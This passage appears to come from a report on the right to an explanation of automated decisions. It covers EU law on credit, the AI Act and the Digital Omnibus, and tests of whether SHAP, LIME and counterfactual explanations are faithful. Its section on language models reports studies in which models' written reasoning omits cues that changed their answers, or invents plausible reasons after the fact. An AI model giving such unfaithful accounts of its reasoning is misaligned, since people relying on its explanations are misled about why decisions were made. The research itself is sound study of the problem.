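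Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy", the illusion that a right to information gives people a remedy. They compare it with consent to data sharing, which once protected privacy but online now usually means accepting a policy that people do not read, might not understand and cannot negotiate. Consent has become a formality that legitimises what the company does. A right to an explanation could likewise let a bank answer criticism of its lending by pointing to its explanatory letters, without changing its decisions.

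An explanation also comes after the decision. Edwards and Veale mention the American programs that predict reoffending, which were used for years before evidence of bias against Black defendants emerged. An explanation at that stage is of little use to someone who has already served a longer sentence.

Lawmakers can answer part of this objection by requiring the lender, rather than the applicant, to act first. American lenders must send notices to the applicants they refuse, who then only have to read a letter. Under such a rule, all 200 people with a wrong record in the example above would have a chance to spot the mistake. A right can also be effective when few people use it. If one applicant proves that the bank matches payments to customers by name alone, and someone makes the bank correct its matching, the correction applies to everybody. Organised groups can also use rights that individuals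 neglect. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

The transparency fallacy is a better argument against relying on the right alone than against having it. It would count against the right itself if providing for explanations led legislators and researchers to neglect stronger measures. Edwards and Veale fear this will happen, but that is a prediction about politics. The EU, at least, has since passed the AI Act, which regulates the design of high-risk systems and also gives people a right to an explanation.

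### What Edwards and Veale propose instead

Their preferred tools are already in the GDPR. Two of them are individual rights:

- **Erasure** lets people have their data deleted in certain circumstances, for instance when the controller no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully.
- **Portability** lets people take data they have provided to one organisation and give them to another in a machine-readable form.

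Edwards and Veale think the rights to erasure and data portability may sometimes be at least as useful as an explanation. For the invented bank's applicants, the benefit looks small. One applicant has somebody else's missed payment on record and could have it erased. But the right to correct inaccurate data already allows that, and the applicant first has to learn that the entry exists. The applicant who missed two payments cannot demand the deletion of an accurate record that the bank still has good reason to keep. Portability might help this applicant show a steady income to another lender. Edwards and Veale concede that it is unclear how either right applies to inferences, such as the score.

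The other tools place duties on organisations or offer them incentives. Data protection by design requires controllers to build safeguards into a system as they develop it. Controllers must also prepare a data protection impact assessment before they start any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. In it, they describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. Voluntary certification schemes and privacy seals let an outside body confirm that an organisation meets a standard.

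An impact assessment addresses several of the objections above. The bank has to prepare one without waiting for a complaint, and the assessment can cover all 2,000 applicants at once. If the bank had compared refusal rates by district before launching its score, it might have noticed the late wages. The GDPR requires an assessment when extensive automated profiling leads to significant decisions. This provision omits the word "solely", so a loan officer's click does not remove the duty.

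The assessment also has weaknesses. The bank writes it, chooses which groups to compare and generally does not have to publish it. Organisations could fill in the form as mechanically as people click on consent notices, which would create an "assessment fallacy" like the transparency fallacy. Kaminski's warning about capture by industry applies here. These tools are also part of the GDPR, so, like a right to an explanation, they do not help the pedestrian injured by a car that uses no personal data.

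Edwards and Veale wanted regulators, non-governmental organisations and other independent bodies to have the power to review a system's accuracy, bias and integrity "in the round". American scholars had made similar proposals, including a licensing agency for algorithms modelled on the agency that licenses medicines. Edwards and Veale considered these ideas largely aspirational in the United States, which, unlike Europe, had no general data protection law to build on.

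### Newer laws with a wider right

Several of the scope objections concern the GDPR's wording, which a legislature can change in its own law, as France had already done. Its Digital Republic Act of 2016 lets people ask for an explanation of an administrative decision based on an algorithm, even if an official made the final choice. According to Edwards and Veale, a 2017 decree requires the authority to disclose how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights in the person's case, and the operations the algorithm carried out. The law does not cover private companies, and it exempts areas such as national security and defence. The weights may also mean nothing to the person if the inputs do not correspond to anything recognisable.

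The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 covers the refused loan applicant more directly. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. Consumers can then ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also express their point of view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The lender must inform them of these rights.

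Member states have had to apply the directive through national laws since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros but not mortgages. No court has yet had time to rule on how much detail a "comprehensible" explanation requires. Because the directive pairs the explanation with a review, the applicant with the false entry can get the mistake corrected and the decision reconsidered in one procedure.

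The AI Act's *Article 86* extends beyond credit. It gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of what part the AI system played in reaching a decision and of what the decision mainly consisted of. The person must ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which in the example is the bank and not the firm that built the score. The right depends on three conditions:

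- The deployer made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment, education and access to public benefits.
- The decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person.
- The person considers that it has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The article does not contain the word "solely", so the right applies even when a loan officer clicks "refuse". The right has three exceptions. It does not cover the systems in point 2 of the annex, which concerns critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. Other EU or national laws may restrict it. It also applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right.

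Because of the last exception, Article 86 adds less than its wording suggests. If a decision is solely automated, the person already has a right to an explanation under the GDPR, and borrowers now have one under the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 adds most for people such as job applicants and benefit claimants whose cases a human decides with the help of a system. But it gives them no right to have the decision reviewed, so they must find grounds for a challenge in another law.

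| Law | Which decisions it covers | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | An explanation and, in many cases, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| French Digital Republic Act | Administrative decisions based on an algorithm, with or without an official's involvement | The data, parameters and operations, with weights where appropriate |
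| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation, a chance to respond and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, with or without a human decision-maker | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### Whether Article 86 already applies

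Article 86 of the AI Act and most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In the summer of 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the AI Omnibus, that postponed some of these rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers.

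Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so the right appears to have applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk. A job applicant could argue that the annex itself lists the high-risk systems and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. An employer could reply that no system in the annex legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right has nothing to apply to.

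The employer's argument fits the definitions better, but the choice of which sections to postpone supports the applicant's. Until a court or the legislature settles the matter, people cannot rely on Article 86. Even if it applies, the deployer may have little to tell them, because the rules requiring the provider to supply documentation have been postponed.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

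While these laws were widening the right, the European Commission proposed to loosen the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Its proposal of 19 November 2025, part of the Digital Omnibus package, would replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The new text would allow solely automated decisions on three grounds, which correspond to the present exceptions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such decisions. The safeguards in the third paragraph would remain.

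Business groups welcomed the change. SPCR (2026), the Czech industry confederation, argues that legal ambiguity discourages compliance and innovation, and that three explicit legal bases would bring the GDPR closer to the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the change would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and could make automated decisions the default in employment, credit and access to services.

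The proposal also changes when a decision counts as "necessary" for a contract. An employee of the invented bank could calculate its two-input score by hand. On a strict reading of the present law, automation is therefore not necessary, and the bank needs the applicant's consent or a specific law authorising the decision. Under the proposal, the bank could rely on the contract even though a human could have made the same decision.

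The Commission also wanted to restrict access requests. This could affect explanations more than the new Article 22 would, because the Court of Justice based the right to an explanation on the right of access in Article 15. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, the proposal would let people use the right of access only for data protection purposes. Applicants who want an explanation to help them get a loan or prepare a lawsuit might then not be entitled to one. EDRi adds that controllers could refuse or charge for requests they considered abusive or excessive.

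The EU's data protection authorities responded with a joint opinion in February 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they opposed another part of the package, a narrower definition of personal data. Anyone whose data no longer counted as personal would lose the right of access altogether.

In the Council of the EU, the member states moved some way towards the critics' position. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the compromise, which took the authorities' opinion into account, preserves the prohibition and its limited exceptions.

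The compromise nevertheless keeps much of the Commission's looser test of necessity, but moves it into a recital. According to Recital 38 of the 21 May draft of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a controller may automate a decision that a human could also make, but should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The bank could defend its automated refusals with this recital almost as well as with the Commission's text, although the recital would not bind a court.

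For access requests, the same draft changes the test from the person's purpose to an abusive intention, which the controller must demonstrate. Its examples include people who provoke a refusal so that they can claim compensation, and people who offer to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. A request from someone who only wants to know why a bank refused them a loan would not count as abusive. The draft also treats a request as abusive if it is meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and a bank might try to use those words against an applicant who is already suing it.

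The member states' ambassadors agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White's list of the mandate's main changes to the GDPR covers personal data, biometric checks and AI training, but not Article 22. The drafts of April and May are therefore the best guide to the Council's position on automated decisions and access requests, though they may not match the wording the ambassadors adopted.

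The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its own position. In June, a joint draft report by two of its committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rijo counts more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament cannot negotiate with the Council until it has done so, and the present Article 22 stays in force until the two agree on a final text.

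## Whether explanations report what the model did

The remedies preferred by Kroll and by Edwards and Veale work mostly without explanations of single decisions, but a right to an explanation is of little use if the explanations are unfaithful. An applicant whose letter names the wrong factor may spend two years raising an income that hardly affected the score. Even if SHAP's explanations of single decisions prove unreliable, the bank still has to justify deducting 8 points for a missed payment. That justification requires a reliable description of the rule, which is easy to give for the bank's formula and hard for hundreds of boosted trees.

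Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has a list of a complex model's true reasons to check an explanation against. The bank's formula avoids this problem because anyone can read it, but people who have read it can still disagree about the main reason for a refusal.

### One refusal, two main reasons

The refused applicant earns 36,000 euros, has two missed payments and scores 42. Relative to the average applicant, SHAP attributes −4 points to income and −12 to missed payments. Suppose the bank instead compares the applicant with its mortgage customers, who on average earn 72,000 euros and have one missed payment. Their average score is 40 + 36 − 8 = 68. Income now contributes 0.5 × (36 − 72) = −18 points and missed payments −8 × (2 − 1) = −8, which together account for the 26-point gap between the applicant's score and the mortgage customers' average.

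| Compared with | Score of the comparison | Income | Missed payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 58 | −4 | −12 | Missed payments |
| Mortgage customers | 68 | −18 | −8 | Income |
| Someone with the same income and no missed payments | 58 | 0 | −16 | Missed payments |

All these figures are correct and describe the same formula and the same person. The main reason changes only because the bank chose a different comparison. If the comparison group averages one missed payment, income becomes the main reason once the group's average income passes 52,000 euros.

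If an applicant's record includes someone else's missed payment, the choice of comparison group could determine whether anyone discovers the mistake. Counterfactual explanations avoid this problem because they need no comparison group, but they depend on the choice of distance measure.

Because there is no single true ranking of reasons for an explanation to match, a more workable requirement for faithfulness is that the explanation is true of the model and says what it compares the person with. "Your income lowered your score by 18 points relative to our mortgage customers" meets this requirement, but "Your income was the main reason" doesn't because it gives no comparison.

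### Sanity checks on image classifiers

An explanation of a model should at least change when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do this for programs that classify images. A saliency map is a feature attribution that highlights the pixels that mattered most to an image's classification.

One test compared the maps from a trained network before and after its weights were replaced with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. Another compared the maps from a network trained on the true labels with those from a network trained on images whose labels had been shuffled, so that it could only memorise them. Two methods passed both tests: the plain gradient (how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly) and a method called GradCAM. Two others, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM,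 produced almost the same maps even when the network's weights were entirely random.

The failures were easy to overlook. A viewer could still make out the bird from a photograph in a map made with a method called integrated gradients, even after much of the network had lost what it had learned and the signs of the attributions were no longer related to the original ones. An edge detector, which traces outlines without any training, produced similar pictures. A viewer might trust such a map because it outlines the bird, even though the outline comes from the photograph rather than the model.

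*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images and the task. It used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for trained and random networks looked clearly different. So a method that fails the original test may still work on other images or tasks. SHAP would pass the test on the bank's formula, since halving the deduction to 4 points changes its value from −12 to −6. But passing is also weak evidence, because a method can respond to changes in the model and still describe it badly.

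### Methods that contradict each other

Another way to test explanations without knowing the true reasons is to apply several methods to the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, 21 of whom had often met conflicting explanations. One recalled a loan refusal in which one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against the refusal.

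The interviewees cared less about the exact figures than about which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations, A and B, have in common:

Feature agreement = |top(A, k) ∩ top(B, k)| / k

If three of the top five features match, agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require each feature to have the same rank or sign.

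They then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several models and four data sets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on a German credit data set with 20 features, and they disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank. On images, however, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90.

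Data scientists had no settled way of choosing between conflicting explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed them conflicting pairs, in 86% of responses they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

Some of this disagreement may be harmless. On the bank's formula, LIME gives income a weight of +0.5 and SHAP gives it −4, which counts as a disagreement about the sign. Both numbers are correct. LIME's is positive because more income raises the score, and SHAP's is negative because this applicant earns less than average. The methods measure different things, so disagreement between them does not prove that either is unfaithful. But an applicant who receives only one of the numbers cannot tell which thing it measures.

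### When the bank chooses the explanation

A developer looking for a fault can try several explanation methods and learn something from each, but a bank that expects a complaint has different interests. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this difference makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for most of the situations the law is meant to address. The bank can choose the method, its settings, the comparison group and the model itself, and nobody can show that one reasonable choice is more correct than another.

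Their experiments show how much these choices can change an explanation. They used four methods to explain a boosted-tree model's income prediction for one person and got four clearly different attributions. On the German credit data, a common type of black-box model had more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the comparison group moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other, much as it does for the bank's applicant.

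Changing the model also changed the explanations. On a medical data set, a linear model and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) agreed on 94% of cases, but their SHAP values could differ even where their predictions agreed. For a typical loan applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression. Models with different rules ought to have different explanations, so these differences don't show that the explanations are unfaithful. But they do allow a bank with several equally accurate models to pick the one whose explanations it likes best. A provider can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

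Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should largely ignore the explanations. Checking them requires permission to run the model on chosen cases, and an examiner with that permission can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing refusal rates for men and women.

This is good advice for a regulator, but a refused applicant usually cannot run the model, and an explanation may be the only information available. Each of the 100 counterfactuals would have changed the decision, so they are all true even though the bank can choose which to report. But the bank may leave out the informative ones. A legislature could limit this by prescribing the comparison group or requiring lenders to report every factor above a certain size, though a bank could still choose its model with the explanations in mind.

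### What a reader can infer from an explanation

Even an explanation that the bank calculates exactly and selects honestly may reveal very little. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine mathematically what someone can conclude from one. The recipient starts with some background knowledge, represented by a set F of models that the lender might be using. Learning the score for the case x₀ rules out some of these models, and the explanation E may rule out more:

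F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

F_explain = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

Here *f* is the lender's real model and *g* is any model it might be. An explanation is informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other people. More exactly, there must be some chance that, for a random sample of cases, the models in F_explain allow fewer combinations of predictions than those in F_predict.

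Suppose the applicant knows that the bank uses a weighted sum of income and missed payments, and that the averages are 44,000 euros and 0.5 missed payments. The applicant can then work out the whole formula from one letter, which gives the score, 42, and the attributions, −4 for income and −12 for missed payments. The weight for income must be −4 / (36 − 44) = 0.5, and the weight for missed payments −12 / (2 − 0.5) = −8. The starting value is 42 − 18 + 16 = 40.

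If the applicant knows only that the bank uses a decision tree, which could have any number of branches, they learn nothing about other cases from the same letter. Günther and colleagues prove that for any finite sample of other applicants, such a tree could give them any scores and still produce these SHAP values. More letters would not help, since the result holds for any finite number of explanations. SHAP becomes informative once the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth, which is the number of tests it can apply in a row. A tree of depth 3, for example, can give at most eight different scores, so it cannot fit every possible pattern.

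Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. "You would have received the loan with an income of 52,000 euros" describes the model's decision at only that income. An applicant who later earns 53,000 euros will expect approval, but an irregular enough model could still reject the application. The statement is more useful if the bank guarantees that it has found the smallest change that works, because every smaller change must then fail. The search programs that lenders would use in practice don't provide that guarantee.

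Günther and colleagues' standard is strict, because an informative explanation must let the recipient rule out some models with certainty. Real lenders' models have limited depth, so the proofs do not show that SHAP values for them are worthless. An informative explanation may also not be useful, since it may rule out very little. Günther and colleagues recommend sending some facts about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation.

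In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, then weighted the ratings by what each article of the AI Act seems to require. SHAP ranked first for the right to an explanation in Article 86, with an average score of 0.8 (1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity). LIME gets 0.4 by the same formula, largely because its random sampling can give different answers for the same case.

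These numbers summarise opinions about the literature and are not direct measurements. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues revised all of them. The top mark for faithfulness depends on the lender computing SHAP values exactly, but many programs approximate them. The ranking is a reason to prefer SHAP to LIME, but the bank cannot use it to decide whether to compare the applicant with average applicants or mortgage customers.

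### The reasons language models give

Many recent language models produce a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. If that text described what led to the answer, separate explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP would be unnecessary.

Researchers cannot determine a model's true reasons by inspecting its network, because the internal process may be too complex. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) describes the usual alternative, in which researchers add a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the model then switches to B, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the cue.

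In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily faithful. Newer models have since replaced both. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of cue on 12 newer or comparable models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. The models' acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on family and training than on size.

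The models also acknowledged some kinds of cue more often than others. When cues about the user's opinion influenced their answers, the models acknowledged 53.9% of them, compared with 35.5% of cues that worked through consistency. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

By a keyword count, the models mentioned the cue in about 87.5% of their working texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. This is the most important result for a refused applicant, because a bank that sends only the final answer would withhold the more faithful text. The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

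Other experiments alter the chain of thought, by inserting a mistake or rewording it, and check whether the answer changes. If it does not, the model probably did not rely on the text. According to the overview *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), models rely on their written reasoning more when the problem requires a lot of computation and when developers have trained them specifically to reason. Large models without that training often bypass their written reasoning. Anthropic researchers who traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it sometimes invented a plausible chain of reasoning for an answer it had been given. If a routine loan decision needs little computation, the model may not have relied much on its written reasons to make it.

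*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a different test, in which other models tried to predict a language model's answers with and without its explanations. Explanations from every model tested improved the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The test is close to the standard that Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed for the law, under which an explanation should let people predict how the system will treat similar cases.

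The two sets of results are compatible. An explanation can describe a model's usual criteria well enough to improve predictions and still omit an improper influence on one decision, which is the omission a court would most want to discover. For example, a language model that screens loan files might truthfully report that it uses income and missed payments, but not mention that a manager's note about the applicant changed the decision.

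Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the existing tests suit self-explanations at all, partly because language models can react strongly to small changes in the input. Comparing their explanations for similar inputs is therefore an unreliable check.

An explanation can also contain only true reasons and still omit one that the applicant needs. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gives an example based on Regulation B, the US rule on credit notices, which advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who fails any of five conditions, and an applicant fails all five. The lender sends a notice that accurately lists four of them. The applicant fixes those four, applies again and is refused because of the fifth.

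### Whether explanations differ between groups

If language models write the letters explaining decisions, they might write better ones for some people than for others. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in the person's name or another sign of gender, race, age or religion. The scenario stated the decision and the model only had to explain it, so the study tests how models write explanations, not whether the explanations are faithful.

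Veldanda reports statistically significant differences on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the main analysis counts only the size of each difference, not its direction, so almost any variation between two texts adds to the total. Changing one man's name to another's might have had a similar effect, but the study did not test this.

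The results that keep the direction of each difference are more informative, but mixed. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and gave slightly more distinct reasons. Explanations for people with Muslim names gave about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those for people with Christian names, though this is based on only 40 pairs. Explanations for racial minorities and white people differed by about two words on average, which was not significant. Of the 25 directional comparisons, four reached the usual threshold for significance, and chance alone would produce about one.

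The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Veldanda also told two of the models to ignore personal characteristics or to treat everyone equally, but neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone. A lender that uses a language model to write its letters would need to compare them across groups, ideally with pairs from the same group as a baseline.

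### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that the problems with post-hoc explanations are a reason to give up black boxes in high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace the model, she argues, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and a refused applicant cannot tell whether theirs is wrong.

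One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model, found that race mattered in that model and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS probably does not work like their simple model, so the apparent effect of race may come from the approximation. If COMPAS had used a published, readable formula, the journalists would not have needed to approximate it.

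Her argument is strongest against methods such as LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one. It is weaker against counterfactuals, such as the claim that an income of 52,000 euros would have led to approval, because anyone with access to the model can check that claim by running that one case.

The proposal also depends on how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. Besides her three-rule rival to COMPAS, Rudin offers a general argument that when data are noisy, many different models predict about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. On credit data, though, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* found a gap in accuracy that lenders care about. Rudin's proposed rule allows for such a gap, since it would forbid a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. Lenders have little reason to search hard for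 such a model, so Rudin also suggests a weaker rule that would make organisations report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

When a complex model is more accurate than a readable one, someone has to weigh accuracy against readability. Suppose the complex model wrongly refuses 700 of 10,000 applicants and the readable one wrongly refuses 800. The readable model is better for applicants only if its clearer reasons let more than 100 additional people get the mistake corrected. If few people complain, the complex model does less harm, even though nobody can explain it properly.

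In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) agrees with Rudin's criticism but thinks language models have made Rudin's remedy impractical in many fields. A decision tree, for example, cannot read a claimant's letter. Leonelli would let the language model read the documents and leave the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram of facts and the probabilities that connect them. Experts would draw up this network in advance. In a benefit claim, the language model would extract the claimant's employment status, income, residency and contributions, and the network would calculate eligibility. The claimant could then challenge any step in the calculation.

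This would let people follow the network's reasoning, but not how the language model interprets the text. If the language model converts "my hours were cut" to "unemployed", the network will reason correctly from a false premise. The network can catch some of these errors by checking whether the extracted facts are consistent, but Leonelli calls the translation from language into the network's categories an unsolved problem.

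A readable model still leaves the bank some discretion, since the bank could choose either missed payments or income as the main reason. The bank can avoid this problem by printing the formula in the letter, but a lender whose model combines hundreds of decision trees cannot. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested such models in a dispute between parties with opposing interests.

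A model can also fall between a readable formula and an unrestricted black box. A lender can use a model too large to read but build it so that a higher income never lowers the score, and prove that this holds. An applicant who learns that an income of 52,000 euros would have been enough can then rely on 53,000 being enough too, provided nothing else changes and the lender keeps the same model.

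## Whether explanations help people recognise wrong decisions

A bank that uses a readable formula can explain every refusal accurately, but someone still has to notice which refusals are wrong. Suppose a loan officer checks refusals before the letters go out. "Missed payments: −12" accurately describes what the formula did, whether or not the refusal was right. To catch a mistake, the officer has to know something the formula leaves out, such as that the applicant's employer pays late, and think of it before the letter is sent.

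Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Researchers measure it by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones people accept. They also measure accuracy, the share of all final decisions that are right, and trust, usually by asking people how much they trust the system. These measures can move in different directions. Imagine that the officer reviews 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong:

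| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 |

The officer is more accurate with explanations, and may well trust the system more, but catches fewer of its mistakes. This would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* could not have detected the problem, because its participants saw only correct advice.

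### Data scientists and readable models

Technical training does not reliably prevent people from misreading explanations. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, examined how data scientists use two popular tools, one of which computes SHAP values. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), eleven AI professionals at Microsoft used the tools on a model trained on income data from the 1994 US census. The tools' charts sometimes helped participants spot missing values, but participants often misread the charts, and some could not describe what a chart showed. The tools also made them more willing to deploy the model, even when they felt something was wrong with it or when the researchers had manipulated the explanations to make no sense.

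A survey of about 200 machine learning professionals found confusion similar to that in the small sample of eleven people. Kaur was surprised that people made up stories to explain oddities in the data. Selbst and Barocas had suspected that people do the same when they explain why a program would associate wolves with snow.

Rudin proposes using models that people can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such a model helps people notice its errors. In four experiments with 3,800 online participants, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and nearly the same predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two features or eight, and whether its weights were visible.

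People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so in that sense they understood it. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made them more accurate. The first experiment ended with two unusual apartments, including a one-bedroom with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who could not, even though the weight that caused the error was on their screens. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the country, gave the same result.

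Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that seeing the model's weights distracted people from the apartment itself, and the last two experiments support this explanation. When people estimated all the prices before seeing the model, those who then saw its weights were better at correcting the error than people who saw them in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

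This is a problem for anyone who expects a loan officer to catch errors just by reading the formula. It matters less for Rudin's approach, in which experts inspect a readable model and repair it before anyone uses it. These experts have more time than someone pricing an apartment, and they are looking for faults.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

Several early studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in these studies the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often raises their accuracy, whether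 or not they understand its decisions.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

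The averages hid opposite effects on the beer reviews and the LSAT, where an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people who saw such explanations did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence, perhaps because most readers could spot those mistakes unaided. The explanations of the reviews were highlighted words chosen by LIME. The researchers also tried highlighting phrases chosen by a person, but this brought no significant gain, so poor explanations were probably not the main cause.

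Most participants in these experiments were not professionals, but Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays, and were right 73.0% of the time without help. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with explanations that marked parts of the image. A systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them.

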